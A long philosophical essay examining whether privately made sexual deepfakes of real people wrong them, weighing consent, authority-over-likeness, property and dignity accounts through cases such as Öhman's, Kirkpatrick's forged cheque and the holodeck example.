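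More plausibly, the link does break. In an image of a million pixels, one borrowed pixel is a millionth of the whole. If a generator learned from a billion photographs and each counted equally, one photograph would contribute a thousandth as much as that pixel. This calculation is crude, since a photograph's contribution to a trained model isn't a neat fraction. But anyone who thinks one borrowed pixel is too little to matter should think the same of one photograph in the training data, at least when the resulting image doesn't look like anyone in particular.

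The fourth step relies on the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of the audience it was produced for will use it as pornography. Rea thinks a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life*, but the same photograph would be in *Hustler*. Benn infers that somebody can make pornography out of an innocent picture by changing what surrounds it, such as by placing a bikini photograph on a hard-core website or putting a woman's face on a performer's body.

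The definition works well for magazines. A privately generated picture has an audience of one, so whether it is pornography depends on what its maker intends to do with it. Makers often say they only wanted to try the technology. If one of them undresses the colleague to see whether the app works, laughs at the result and deletes it, the picture was arguably never pornography, but she would still object to it.

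The definition can also include too much. Someone with a foot fetish who crops the holiday photograph to show only the colleague's feet has produced an image for an audience that will use it sexually. The image is pornography by Rea's test, and it requires her consent by Benn's argument. If so, it is hard to see why moving the uncropped photograph into a private folder of pornography would not also require her consent, given what Benn says about the website. Yet most people would probably call the folder distasteful without thinking that it required her consent.

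Benn could avoid the first problem by saying that sexual content requires consent regardless of its maker's purpose. The image of the undressed colleague would then require consent, but the cropped image of feet would not. That seems closer to what people object to, though it gives up a definition that Benn likes because it includes fetish material.

**What counts as consent.** The colleague accepted the site's terms when she joined, and they may well allow others to reuse the photographs she posted there. Benn argues that this is consent in name only, because hardly anyone reads such terms or can easily refuse them. Sexual consent also has stricter rules than other kinds. If you are unconscious, a person you have nominated may consent to surgery for you, but nobody may consent for you to sex or to pornography of you.

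Benn suggests that we arguably can't sign away sexual consent in advance either, as a "blank cheque". Taken strictly, this would mean that an adult performer who invites her fans to make whatever fakes of her they like is wronged by each fan who does. It is better to read the suggestion as a demand that people know roughly what they are agreeing to. The performer does, and the colleague who clicked "accept" did not. (Consent may not excuse everything, since a picture might degrade someone who agreed to it, and an AI system would also need some way to check that the person had agreed.)

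### Stories without photographs

A written story about the colleague identifies her by name or by details that fit only her, without using her photographs or depicting her visually. Benn's argument is about images, so as it stands it does not cover the story.

English courts have had less difficulty with stories. In 2008, a couple won an injunction against a novella that depicted them, thinly disguised, in what the judge called "unsavoury and fictitious sexual activities". Moosavian uses the case to show that invented sexual details can breach privacy. English judges treat pictures as more intrusive than text, and one recently assessed damages on that basis. But the novella's author had threatened to put it online, so the case is little evidence of how a court would treat a story kept private.

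If we extend Benn's argument to stories, because a name can connect a story to a person as surely as a face connects a picture to one, then it seems to cover the diary entry about Anna too. We could try to distinguish them by saying that a diary records the writer's own thoughts while a story attributes words and desires to someone else, but an entry that describes a dream about Anna in detail does both. If we don't extend the argument, a chatbot may write the user a long erotic story about the colleague without wronging her at all, while a blurry fake nude does wrong her. Both results are uncomfortable, but the diary is the stronger reason for caution about extending the argument, because a requirement that covered everything people write about their desires for one another would be very intrusive.

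### Why sexual images, and not haircuts?

Suppose the user takes the holiday photograph to a hairdresser and asks for the same cut, perhaps after having an AI tool put the colleague's hair on the user's own head. The user hasn't asked the colleague's permission, but hardly anyone would say that it was needed.

Yet most of Benn's argument also applies to the haircut example. The photograph resembles the colleague and records light from her. The AI tool alters it without destroying its link to her, and the hairdresser gives it a context the colleague never had in mind. The example differs from the fake nude only in not being sexual, so the argument depends on the claim that sexual images need consent when other images do not.

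Benn supports that claim mainly by analogy, saying that making sexual photographs creates a special demand for consent, as sexual activity does. Benn sets aside the question of what is special about consent in these matters as beyond the paper's scope, and to that extent assumes the answer.

The assumption isn't unreasonable. Nearly everyone believes that sex and sexual photographs require consent, whatever the explanation, and Benn challenges anyone who believes this but wants to exempt fakes. A defender of B can reply that sex involves a person's body and a secret sexual photograph exposes it, while a fake does neither. Benn shows that a fake is still a picture of the person, which is important, but doesn't show that this is why the photograph required consent. The drawing class is the best evidence that it is, because the photograph there exposes nothing the student hadn't seen, but that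 photograph is still a picture of the model's real body.

Benn thinks some other uses of a person's image may also need consent, such as putting someone in an advertisement, illustrating an article about obesity, or faking a politician's speech. These uses are all public. If the user made a toothpaste advertisement with the colleague's face for private amusement and then deleted it, few people would think she had been wronged. A sexual picture would be unusual in needing her consent even when nobody else sees it, so it is more important to explain why it would.

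Räsänen makes a similar point by comparing two deepfakes that someone might make and share of Giorgia Meloni, one pornographic and one of her eating an apple. She has consented to neither, but we judge the pornographic one far more harshly. The absence of consent can't explain that difference, so something about sex must. The survey by Brigham and colleagues supports this for private videos, since far fewer people objected to a partner's secret video of them playing a sport than to a sexual one.

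Räsänen thinks this creates a problem for anyone who accepts that people may sell pornography of themselves on OnlyFans. If sex is special, Räsänen argues, it should be an intimate expression of love, and performers are wrong to sell it to strangers. If it isn't, a pornographic fake should be no worse than the apple.

One of several solutions Räsänen considers is that pornographic fakes are wrong because they damage reputations. But in a deeply racist society, where people would think less of a man for talking to someone of another race, a fake of him doing so might ruin him, and we may be inclined to blame the racism and not the video. Räsänen also thinks most of us would still object to pornographic fakes if people stopped shaming those who appear in pornography. Nor can damage to reputation explain any wrong in Öhman's case, because nobody will think less of A.

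Another suggestion is that fakes do a greater wrong to people who regard sex as special. Räsänen replies that it would then be less wrong to fake an OnlyFans performer than to fake Meloni, which most people would reject. The philosopher Fiona Woollard offers a third suggestion, that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen asks why it should, and suspects the answer will again be that sex is special, which would count against OnlyFans.

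That last inference doesn't follow, because something can matter so much to people that they should control it themselves without there being only one proper thing to do with it. Stealing and publishing someone's diary is much worse than publishing their shopping list because of what diaries contain, but that doesn't make it wrong to publish your own. A performer who sells her own videos decides what to do with her sexuality, and someone who fakes a video of her takes that decision away. So we can consistently accept OnlyFans and condemn the fakes, as many people do.

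The diary comparison answers Räsänen's dilemma, but it doesn't fully explain why control over sexual images matters when no one else will see them. A published diary hurts its owner because other people read it, and even a thief who read it alone would learn the owner's secrets. B learns nothing about A and reveals nothing to others, so the only decision B could be taking away from A is whether such a video should exist. *Deepfakes at face value* argues that this is enough to wrong A, on the ground that people have an interest in authority over their own image. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the haircut is different.

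## Authority over one's own likeness

If a fake sex video of the colleague goes round the office, people who have worked with her for years may start to see her differently, and she will have had no say in it. Two accounts hold that deepfakes are wrong because they interfere with how others see a person. These accounts explain well why distributing a deepfake is wrong, but they don't easily explain what is wrong with a video that only its maker sees.

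### Control over how others see you

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues that people have a right to *digital self-representation*. This right forbids others to turn digital data representing someone's face or voice into hyper-realistic footage that shows the person in a way they would object to. It doesn't give people general control over how others portray them online. It doesn't cover a cartoon or a written story about the colleague, or a realistic video that she wouldn't mind.

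Part of the argument comes from Kant, who argued that people have wills of their own, so nobody may use them merely as a means to somebody else's ends. To explain why faces and voices matter so much, De Ruiter draws on debates about face transplants and on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that we *are* our bodies and do not merely have them. Other people recognise us by our faces and voices, and their responses help to make us who we are socially. Kate, the target of a deepfake sex video, told a journalist that "you desperately want to say, ‘That’s not me!’" Her reaction makes sense if her face represents her in a way that other parts of her body do not.

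B's video is a harder case. De Ruiter writes that a pornographic deepfake would wrong the person in it even if nobody else saw it, but the person in that example has seen it, and A will never see B's video. The Kantian part of the argument might still apply to B. The part about faces describes how a person's identity takes shape among other people, and B's video plays no role in that. De Ruiter also qualifies the claim that people would not wish to appear this way, adding "or at least not in footage shared with others".

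Story and Jenkins (2023) are more definite, arguing that people have a right that others not tamper with their *social identity*, roughly who they are to the people around them. The right protects our interest in shaping our own relationships. Someone who circulates a fake of the colleague interferes with her relationships with her manager, her friends and her brother. Realistic video is especially worrying because viewers find it harder to doubt than a rumour or a drawing.

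Tampering, however, implies intent. Someone who makes a private deepfake need not intend to change anything about the social identity of the person in it, so making one isn't necessarily tampering. Story and Jenkins therefore hesitate to call private making inherently wrong. They do accept that a private deepfake can affect how its maker treats the person in it, and they think this is often a reason not to make one.

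Some private makers have the relevant intention. Suppose a junior employee makes a humiliating video of his manager to stop feeling intimidated by her in meetings. He means to change how at least one person, himself, sees her, and he might succeed. Story and Jenkins's reasoning seems to count against him more than against B, although both videos stay hidden.

### The power to forbid

In *Deepfakes at face value*, the Oxford philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick objects that both accounts explain why spreading a deepfake is wrong but not why making one is. Kirkpatrick therefore needs an interest of A's that B can disregard without changing anything else in A's life, and finds one in David Owens's work.

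Owens wants to explain bare wrongings, such as the careful trespasser's nap. Taylor (2013), reviewing Owens's book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, discusses a case in which an unreliable friend promises to repay a loan. You never believe him, and you don't care about the money. You lose nothing you care about if he doesn't repay it, yet the promise still gives him a reason to, and he wrongs you if he ignores it.

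Owens's explanation is that we care about what other people are allowed to do as well as what they do. An *authority interest* is an interest in having the power to permit or forbid what others do, apart from any benefit that power brings. *Liberty, Equality, Authority* (Owens 2026) describes this authority as a power to change people's obligations by declaration. For example, a guest may sit on your sofa until you ask him to leave, and then he may not. Owens thinks having such powers is good for us in itself.

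This interest can be satisfied even when others disobey. Taylor explains that your interest in authority over the friend is satisfied as long as he would wrong you by breaking his promise, and it usually makes no difference whether he keeps it. Likewise, if A has authority over sexual images of A, A still has it after B makes one without permission. Kirkpatrick blurs this point by writing that the victim "loses" authority over their representation. If A lost that authority when B made the first video, B could make a second one without wronging A.

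Healey, who complained that such interests explain nothing until we know how they make a life go better, has two further objections. The first is that Owens ties these interests to social conventions. Owens holds that trespass is a bare wrong only where people recognise property, and accepts that even rape, considered apart from the harm it does, is wrong only against a background of convention. Healey finds that incredible. This view is also hard to apply to private deepfakes, because the technology is so new that a convention may not exist yet. Large majorities in the survey by Brigham and colleagues objected to secret sexual videos, which suggests that one exists or is forming, at least in the United States. But then B's conduct might have been innocent in 2017 and be wrong now only because other people's attitudes have changed.

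The other objection is that Owens's theory doubles the number of wrongs. Under it, a surgeon who operates without consent and injures the patient commits one wrong against the patient's authority and another by causing the injury. Yet we seem to care mainly about the patient's interests in health and control over their own body. Kirkpatrick accepts a similar doubling for deepfakes, calling the harms "secondary" but no less serious. This is less strange than the surgeon's case because making a fake and sharing it are separate acts, and different people may do them.

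Taylor suggests that we may be able to explain bare wrongings without authority interests. A social practice has to be simple enough to learn, and people must be able to tell whether others are following it. Its rules will therefore cover some unusual cases in which obeying them benefits nobody. Taylor's example, adapted from Owens, is a father who has lost interest in his adult children. They don't care whether he keeps in touch, but he still has a duty as their father to do so.

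This fits Öhman's case rather well. "Don't make sexual images of people without asking" is an easy rule to follow. A rule with an exception for images that nobody could discover would be much harder to enforce, since anyone could claim the exception. B would then be breaking a good rule when doing so hurts no one. The same reasoning would explain why fantasies are exempt, because Taylor argues that practices can't govern thoughts and feelings that others can't check. Someone could accept all this without believing that authority is good for us in itself.

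### Forged performances

To get from authority in general to authority over one's likeness, Kirkpatrick appeals to an interest in *authorship*, meaning an interest in being the only source of the actions and performances that people attribute to you. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have an interest, for its own sake, in deciding what others may do with certain things that are theirs.
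2. Their authorship of their own actions and performances is among those things.
3. AI tools can use a person's biometric features, such as face and voice, to generate performances that the person never gave.
4. So people have a right that nobody use their features in this way without permission.
5. B uses A's features in this way, and so wrongs A, whatever happens to the video.

A's decision to post the original footage makes no difference, because making a picture public does not give everyone permission to use it however they like. It also does not matter whether A cares much about appearances, because even people who never think about their public image have an interest in who acts in their name.

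Kirkpatrick supports the fourth step with two cases. In the first, A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before A pays, B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. B has received only what A owed, but has still wronged A by making a payment that only A had the authority to make. Kirkpatrick thinks B would have wronged A even if B had died before cashing the cheque.

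In the second case, a pornographic actor has willingly filmed a scene that is now widely available. Someone hires a body double to re-enact it frame by frame and uses AI to put the actor's face on the double. The copy looks exactly like the original, so viewers learn nothing new about the actor and form no false beliefs about what the actor has done. Story and Jenkins's right gives the actor little ground to object, because the copy doesn't change the actor's social identity. Kirkpatrick thinks the person who made the copy still wrongs the actor by forging a performance.

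This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a deepfake is acceptable if it is accurate. But the maker distributes the copy, which might compete with the real film and cost the actor money. Suppose instead that a fan who has bought the film makes the duplicate at home, watches it once and deletes it. The fan sees exactly what the actor agreed to let customers see, so if the fan wrongs the actor, it must be because of how the file was made. Kirkpatrick would presumably say that the fan does wrong the actor, but many people who are uneasy about B would find the fan merely odd. Their unease about B would then come less from the forgery than from the fact that A never agreed to appear in pornography.

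The cheque analogy has a similar weakness. People forge cheques to pass them off as real, and B intended to do that even if B died on the way to the bank. If a bored clerk copies A's signature onto scrap paper to see if it can be done, then shreds the paper, A has little to complain about, even if the copy is perfect. B's private video is more like the clerk's copy, since B doesn't mean to pass it off as real. Kirkpatrick replies that deception doesn't matter, because forging a signature is wrong even if the bank spots the fake. That is true, but the forger was still trying to act in A's name.

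The interest in authorship also concerns actions that people attribute to us. Nobody attributes B's video to A, not even B, who knows how it was made. Kirkpatrick holds that the wrong lies in producing the video, regardless of who sees it. If that is right, we must have an interest in being the author even of performances that nobody thinks are ours, and it is harder to explain why that interest would matter to us.

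### Likeness as property

A simpler view is that people own their likenesses. Kirkpatrick cites Sturino (2023), who argues that deepfakes made without consent violate a property right in one's own likeness. Kirkpatrick thinks this is compatible with the view based on authority, because authority may be what makes property valuable.

Owens traces property rights and rights over one's body to the same interest in identifying with things, which gives us an interest in controlling them. Everyone needs to identify with their own body, while many different possessions can satisfy the interest in property. A face is an obvious thing to identify with, so this account might give the explanation Healey asked for. But it might justify rights over too much, since people also identify with their names and life stories.

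Ordinary property is an awkward model for a likeness. A thief who takes a bicycle deprives its owner of it, but B can depict A without depriving A of the likeness. Owners can also sell their property, so if the colleague's likeness were ordinary property, she could sell a company the permanent right to make pornography with it and would have no complaint about anything the company made afterwards. Rights over the body seem a closer model, because we generally think people can withdraw permission to touch them.

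American law treats likenesses somewhat like property. The *right of publicity* gives people varying degrees of control over commercial uses of their names, likenesses and other identifying features. In 1977, the Supreme Court sided with a "human cannonball" whose act a broadcaster had televised without his permission. In a 1992 case, the singer Tom Waits won damages from the snack company Frito-Lay over an advertisement in which another singer imitated his voice.

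These cases show that the law recognises some authority over one's likeness, but partly for economic reasons. The Supreme Court wanted performers to have an incentive to invest in their acts. That reason doesn't apply here, because B sells nothing and the colleague has no act to protect. Kirkpatrick agrees that the right of publicity is too narrow to explain what is wrong with non-commercial fakes.

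Goodyear (2026) thinks the right of publicity could still be a model for dealing with deepfakes because it has features of both privacy and intellectual property. If it counts as intellectual property, people could hold platforms liable for deepfakes, because Section 230, an American statute, protects platforms from many claims about what their users post but not from intellectual property claims. That would help someone whose fake is circulating, but it has no bearing on B. Similarly, a Danish proposal described in Young's *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (2026) would protect people against realistic digital imitations only when someone makes them available to the public.

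### Depicting a person and simulating one

Kirkpatrick's view would be implausible if it gave people a veto over every use of their image, and *Deepfakes at face value* tests it on four uses that seem permissible:

- **Haircut:** someone copies a stranger's haircut from a photograph.
- **Oil painting:** a hobbyist paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a public photograph.
- **Satire:** an animator draws a crude caricature of a politician in embarrassing, invented situations.
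- **Yearbook:** someone uses a public yearbook photograph to stimulate a private sexual fantasy.

Kirkpatrick permits the first three because they involve *depicting* a person. A painter looks at the celebrity and uses their own skill to interpret what they see, and the painting isn't presented as something the celebrity did. A deepfake instead *simulates* its subject, with the program using the person's features as raw material to generate a performance.

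The yearbook case needs a separate explanation, because the person uses the photograph only as a prompt for thought and makes nothing outside their own mind. For Kirkpatrick, authority interests concern acts that shared rules can regulate, and a private thought is not such an act. Kirkpatrick answers Öhman's dilemma the same way, since B produces something that exists outside B's head. But the man who draws his colleague in a notebook also produces something outside his head, so Kirkpatrick would have to excuse him on the ground that he only depicts her.

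The distinction between depicting and simulating relies on whether a program generates the image from the person's features and whether the result looks like something the person did. These usually go together, but in some cases only one is true.

| What someone makes | A program generates it from the person's features | It looks like a recording of the person |
|---|---|---|
| An oil painting | No | No |
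| A fake nude edited by hand | No | Yes |
| An AI-generated caricature | Yes | No |
| A harmless AI face swap | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-written erotic story | No | No |
| The video in Öhman's case | Yes | Yes |

If a skilled retoucher puts the colleague's face on a performer's body without using AI, the skill is the retoucher's own, as it is with the painter, but the picture may be indistinguishable from one made by a nudify app. The effort involved would hardly make it less upsetting to her. Kirkpatrick extends the authority view to secret filming and to sharing real intimate images, neither of which requires AI, and so would presumably condemn the retoucher too. That is sensible, and it fits the case of the singer who imitated Tom Waits, who also relied on skill, though Waits still had a good claim. But it means that doing the work yourself is no excuse, so the painter needs a different defense.

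**A generated caricature.** Suppose someone uploads a politician's photograph and asks an AI tool for the sort of cartoon the animator drew. The cartoon is a simulation because the program uses the politician's face as raw material. If that is enough to make it wrong, then the same cartoon is wrong when a program generates it but permissible when an animator draws it. If the cartoon is permissible because it obviously isn't a recording, then the user with the holiday photograph can avoid wronging the colleague by asking for a cartoon nude of her, which she would probably object to as well.

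The authority view appears to condemn even a harmless face swap, in which the user puts the colleague's face on the hero of an old western, laughs and deletes the clip. The clip has both features in the table, as B's video does. The other accounts avoid this result more easily. De Ruiter's right applies only if the colleague would object, and Story and Jenkins consider silly swaps like this innocuous because they have no social significance.

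Kirkpatrick could reply that the user does wrong the colleague, but only slightly. Taylor notes that on Owens's theory, obligations can be trivial and easily overridden by other considerations. The swap might be no worse than cutting across the corner of her lawn. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain the difference between the western and the pornographic video. The user has ignored her authority equally in both cases, so the pornographic video must be worse because of its sexual content. Her authority makes the decision hers, but to explain why some decisions matter so much more than others, Kirkpatrick would need to say what is special about sex. Benn also left that question open in arguing that sexual images require consent.

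A narrower right would allow the western. Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, responded to the Grok scandal by proposing a "right not to be generated". Madung agrees with Kirkpatrick that the violation occurs when the system processes someone's likeness, and thinks distribution multiplies the injury. But Madung would mainly restrict processing for sexual, fraudulent or impersonation purposes. This gives more plausible results, but authority over one's likeness can't by itself justify the choice of purposes.

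**Therapy with a deepfake.** *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* discusses a treatment that raises a more serious worry that the authority view condemns too much. A patient with post-traumatic stress after sexual violence confronts a deepfake of the perpetrator, who may not have agreed to it. On the authority view, the therapist wrongs a perpetrator who hasn't agreed, though the patient's recovery may well justify it. Some people will think the perpetrator has no complaint in the first place. Kirkpatrick could perhaps reply that attackers forfeit some authority over their likeness, but that would be an addition to the view.

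### Stories and chatbots

The view may also be too narrow. An AI-written erotic story could identify the colleague by her name and job without using her face or voice. The right Kirkpatrick describes concerns biometric features, so such a story seems to fall outside it.

Yet it is odd for that right to cover the picture but not the story, because the interest in authorship that is supposed to justify it applies to the story at least as well. Kirkpatrick complains that a deepfake forces its subject to "speak" or "act" without their will. The colleague only stands on a beach in a fake nude based on the holiday photograph, while in a thirty-page story she talks, flirts and makes decisions.

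We could extend the right to names and biographical details, but that would threaten satire, novels about real politicians and the diary entry about Anna. Exempting people who do their own writing would not be a good solution either, since the retoucher's labour was no excuse. Writing about someone differs from ordering thirty pages about them with a one-sentence request, but the difference doesn't seem large enough to make one innocent and the other a serious wrong.

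Young extends Kirkpatrick's view to some kinds of text. The *Right Not to Be Simulated* is a claim against anyone who, without permission, creates or uses an interactive stand-in for a particular person. Young's main examples come from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which an engineer, Barclay, uses the holodeck, a room that produces lifelike simulations, to make responsive copies of his colleagues. One is a sexualised version of the ship's counsellor. Young thinks Barclay may imagine her as he likes, but the copy is different because it exists outside his mind and answers him. A chatbot that a user has told to reply as a colleague also counts as a stand-in, even if it keeps nothing after the conversation ends.

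An erotic chatbot that speaks as the colleague would therefore infringe this right, while the thirty-page story would not, because nobody can talk to it. That difference may matter more to the user than to the colleague. Young also thinks the claim against someone who uses a simulation once, deletes it and is never found out may be "very weak and readily outweighed", whereas Kirkpatrick says that merely creating a deepfake can be a serious moral wrong.

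### Where intuitions run out

Kirkpatrick concedes that not everyone will agree that B wrongs A. Private deepfakes do not attract the near-universal condemnation that the rape of an unconscious person does, since to some people they look like fantasy with better equipment. *Deepfakes at face value* calls this "a genuine intuition stalemate" and limits its ambition accordingly. It offers an explanation to people who already think B does wrong. (Kirkpatrick also argues that private deepfakes express domination, drawing on Rae Langton's account of pornography as subordination, but that appeals to more than authority.)

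For those people, the explanation has two advantages. It makes the complaint A's own, which Öhman's appeal to gender inequality did not, and it explains why A's permission would remove the complaint. But someone who sees nothing wrong in B's conduct can accept the verdict on the cheque and still deny that anybody has authority over images that only their maker sees.

A variation on Öhman's case may help people work out which view they hold. Suppose A's profile carries the notice "Nobody may make sexual images of me, even in private." B reads it and makes the video anyway. If the notice makes B's conduct worse, A seems to have some power to forbid such images, because a declaration can change what B may do only if A has the authority to make it. But A could also have written "Nobody may fantasise about me", and most people would say B was free to ignore that. Anyone who thinks the first notice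 has as little force as the second has no reason yet to accept Kirkpatrick's view.

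## Dignity, objectification and degrading images that are not sexual

Someone who thinks people have no authority over images of them that only the maker sees might still object that the maker treats the person depicted like a thing. This objection appeals to *dignity*, the standing someone has simply as a person. Treating someone as having less than that standing is a *dignitary wrong*. It needn't involve sex. An employee who makes a video of his manager crawling across the office floor, begging to keep her job, may commit one too.

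The idea owes most to Kant's formula of humanity, which de Ruiter also draws on and which forbids using people merely as a means. Under this rule, passengers may use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, as long as they also treat him as someone with a will of his own.

*The Wrongness of Rape* (Gardner and Shute, 2000) gives a simple version of the reasoning behind the formula. Useful things have value because they are useful to people. This explains their value only if people matter too, and people can't matter only because they are useful to other people, or the explanation would be circular. Anyone who treats a person purely as something useful therefore treats that person as a thing.

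### Ways of treating a person as a thing

Philosophers call this *objectification*. Martha Nussbaum distinguished seven forms of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* starts from her list. Some of these forms fit the video in Öhman's case better than others.

| Form of objectification | Does B's video fit? |
|---|---|
| Using someone as a tool | Yes, if using A's likeness counts as using A |
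| Treating someone as lacking self-determination | Probably, since B knows that A would disapprove |
| Treating someone as lacking agency | Partly: the figure moves, but only as B directs |
| Treating someone as interchangeable with other objects | Not A, whom B chose, but perhaps the actor whose body B used |
| Treating someone as having no boundaries | Only within the video |
| Treating someone as property | B owns a file, not A |
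| Treating someone's feelings as irrelevant | Probably, since B ignores how A would feel |

Rae Langton later added three more: reducing people to their bodies, reducing them to their appearance, and treating them as unable to speak. Nearly any nude picture, even a respectful life drawing, reduces its subject to a body or an appearance to some extent.

An act can fit Nussbaum's list of forms of objectification without being wrong. Her example is using a lover's stomach as a pillow, which is harmless between people who otherwise respect each other. She worries most about using a person merely as a tool.

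The philosopher Karen Lancaster applies both lists to sex robots that look like a particular person. In one case, Roy builds a robot that looks like Katie, with her permission. In another, Fred builds one that looks like Jane, over her protests. Lancaster finds roughly five of the ten features in Roy's conduct and nine in Fred's, and concludes that Fred wrongs Jane while Roy does not wrong Katie. (Neither man can wrong the robot, which is just an object.)

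Much of the difference comes from Fred overriding Jane's refusal. Nobody has asked the colleague about the holiday photograph, so the user hasn't silenced her in the same way, though he may have avoided asking because he could guess the answer. Consent is also decisive in Lancaster's comparison, where Katie's permission makes Roy's robot acceptable even though it still objectifies her to some degree. Objectification is more than another name for missing consent only if it explains something that missing consent doesn't.

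### The argument from expression

One way to connect B's editing of a file with A's standing as a person is through what the editing expresses:

1. B uses A's likeness purely as an instrument for B's own pleasure.
2. Using a person's likeness in that way expresses that the person's will does not count.
3. Expressing this about a person wrongs that person, even if nobody else ever hears it.
4. So B wrongs A.

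Kirkpatrick defends a similar view in *Deepfakes at face value*, describing the message of a private deepfake as "your likeness is mine to reconfigure; your interests do not matter."

Kirkpatrick relies partly on Langton, who argued in 1993 that pornography can itself subordinate women, as well as causing other people to do so. Langton compares pornography to speech that changes people's standing. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacted that Black people could not vote, the words themselves ranked Black people as inferior, but only because the legislator had authority. The same words from a drunk in a bar would have been only an insult. Langton accepts that pornography, too, can subordinate people only if it has authority over its audience. B has no power to set A's rank and no audience to accept B's ruling, so B's private image is at most an insult that no one else hears.

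Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call deepfake pornography "virtual domination", an extreme form of objectification aimed at particular women. They describe Reddit users who ordered videos of a chosen actress in a chosen sex act as casually as they might choose pizza toppings. The makers combined one woman's face with another's torso, treating both as parts. But the users wanted the faces of particular celebrities, ex-girlfriends or acquaintances, which Rini and Cohen take as a sign that the appeal lies partly in power over a specific woman. The users treated only the performer whose body appeared in the video as interchangeable. She hadn't agreed to this use either, so she may have a complaint of her own.

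These were videos that people requested and traded. Rini and Cohen present virtual domination as a kind of harm, but it is less clear that B dominates A. B has complete power over a figure that looks like A, but novelists have the same power over characters they base on people they know. To call this domination of A, we would have to show that what B does to the figure is something B does to A.

### A rape that never comes to light

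The undiscovered rape that counts heavily against the harm account also bears on the third premise, because the rapist seems to deny the victim's standing without the victim ever knowing. In Gardner and Shute's version, a bus kills the rapist as he leaves the house, so the rape can't affect anyone's future, even his. They regard this as the "pure case" of rape because it has none of the usual consequences and is still plainly wrong. They argue that it is wrong because the rapist reduces a person to something for his use.

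They also argue that the wrong must come before any distress. Victims who know what happened often feel humiliated. If rape were wrong only because people react badly to it, victims would have no reason to react badly, and we would have to call them irrational. Nagel reasons in much the same way about betrayal. The argument also applies to a woman who finds a fake nude of herself and feels degraded. However, she may also be reacting to a betrayal or to the fear that the picture has been shared, so her distress is weaker evidence that an image nobody found would have degraded her.

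Gardner and Shute reject the idea that rape is wrong because people own their bodies. On that view, a rapist could reply that he only borrowed something its owner wasn't using. The victim could answer that owners may leave their things unused, but then both would be talking about her body as a thing that exists to be used. This is a further reason not to treat a person's likeness as property.

Their account is hard to apply to B because a photograph, unlike a body, isn't part of a person. Gardner and Shute themselves warn against condemning an act for resembling rape unless it shares what makes rape wrong. On their view, rape is wrong because it uses a person, and B uses only pictures of one. Lancaster draws on the same case to explain how Fred wrongs Jane, and faces the same difficulty because a robot with Jane's face isn't Jane.

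Lancaster's best answer is an example in which someone makes photorealistic drawings of you and stabs them. That act is directed at you, as it would not be if the drawings showed an invented character. This seems right, but an act can be directed at someone without being done to them, as with a sexual fantasy about a colleague or a curse muttered alone in the car.

Gardner and Shute explain why sex is special, which the consent and authority accounts did not. They think it is always wrong to treat people as mere things, but that what counts as doing so depends partly on what acts mean in a given society. Our society sees sex, perhaps too romantically, as the union of two people who both want it. Rape inverts that ideal, which is why it can humiliate even someone who never shared it. Copying a haircut has no comparable meaning. Similarly, B takes an act that is supposed to involve two willing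 people and depicts it using A's face, without A's participation. This would explain why more people object to a sexual video than to one of somebody playing a sport.

### Contempt without an audience

An unsent letter still has a meaning, because its words have public meanings. If sexual images also have social meanings, then B's video can have one whatever B intends, even if nobody else ever sees it. That might be enough to defend the second premise.

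The third premise is harder to defend. Suppose the user writes in a diary, "What Anna wants doesn't matter," and sincerely means it. That sentence states openly what Kirkpatrick thinks a private deepfake expresses. It is an ugly thing to write, but few people would say that writing it wrongs Anna. If explicit contempt in a hidden diary doesn't wrong her, it is hard to see how a hidden video that only implies contempt could wrong her merely by what it expresses.

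A defender could drop the claim about expression and say instead that B *treats* A as if A's will didn't count. This is closer to Gardner and Shute's view that objectification lies in how we treat people, regardless of how we see them. A man who thinks of women as delicate creatures in need of a protector may treat them as objects even with good intentions. This account also fits the rape case better, since rape would be wrong even if it expressed nothing.

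But the defender then has to explain why making the video is a way of treating A when writing in the diary isn't a way of treating Anna. The natural answer is that B disregarded A's will about something that was A's to decide. That may be true, but it relies on the claim that people have a right to decide whether others make sexual images of them, which the consent and authority accounts were meant to establish. Dignity may explain why violating that right is serious, but it doesn't show that the right exists.

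### A fault in the maker

Perhaps B's conduct reveals something bad about B without wronging A. *Robots rape and representation* discusses robots that refuse sex and struggle if the user continues. It separately considers whether it is wrong to rape such a robot and whether it is wrong to design one for that purpose. If the robot feels nothing and doesn't look like anyone in particular, its user has no obvious victim, but many of us would still think badly of a man who enjoyed it. So we can condemn what people do in private without supposing that it wrongs anyone, and B's conduct may be another example.

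This explanation can even account for the feeling that depicting a real person is worse. Someone who generates a video of an invented office worker begging may have cruel tastes, but someone who wants the video to show his own manager also bears her ill will, which is a worse fault. We could accept all this and still deny that the manager has a complaint of her own. On this view, the man on Reddit who had put a woman's face into pornography would have good reason to change his ways, but he wouldn't owe her an apology.

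Character is less helpful in explaining cases in which the maker has no ill will. The user who undresses the colleague only to test an app may be thoughtless rather than cruel. If she is still entitled to object, her complaint concerns what he did with her photograph, not what kind of man he is. (A defender of B would reply that she can hate what he did without his having wronged her.)

It is also unclear who is wronged when someone uses the wrong person's photograph. Suppose the employee who hates his manager makes the begging video but accidentally uses a photograph of her identical twin. His character is just as bad as if he had used the right photograph. The authority account suggests that he has wronged the twin, whose face is in the video, while an account based on contempt suggests that he has wronged the manager, whom he meant to degrade. Anyone who finds both answers strange has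 some reason to think that the fault lies in him and that he hasn't wronged either sister.

### Dartboards, effigies and a begging manager

Many people would not mind much if a man pinned his manager's photograph to a dartboard at home. Crowds burn effigies of politicians, and of Guy Fawkes on Bonfire Night in Britain. Both the man and the crowd use someone's likeness to express contempt. If that were enough for a dignitary wrong, burning a politician's effigy would be a clear case, and a worse one than B's secret video, because the politician would almost certainly recognize the contempt. Yet effigies are a familiar form of protest, and many people who dislike them would not say that the crowd wrongs the politician.

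One explanation is that we can feel contempt for someone without denying their standing as a person. We blame people for what they do only because we think they could have acted differently. A man who throws darts at a picture of his manager's face because she cut his pay is treating her as someone responsible for her decision, which he would not do with an object.

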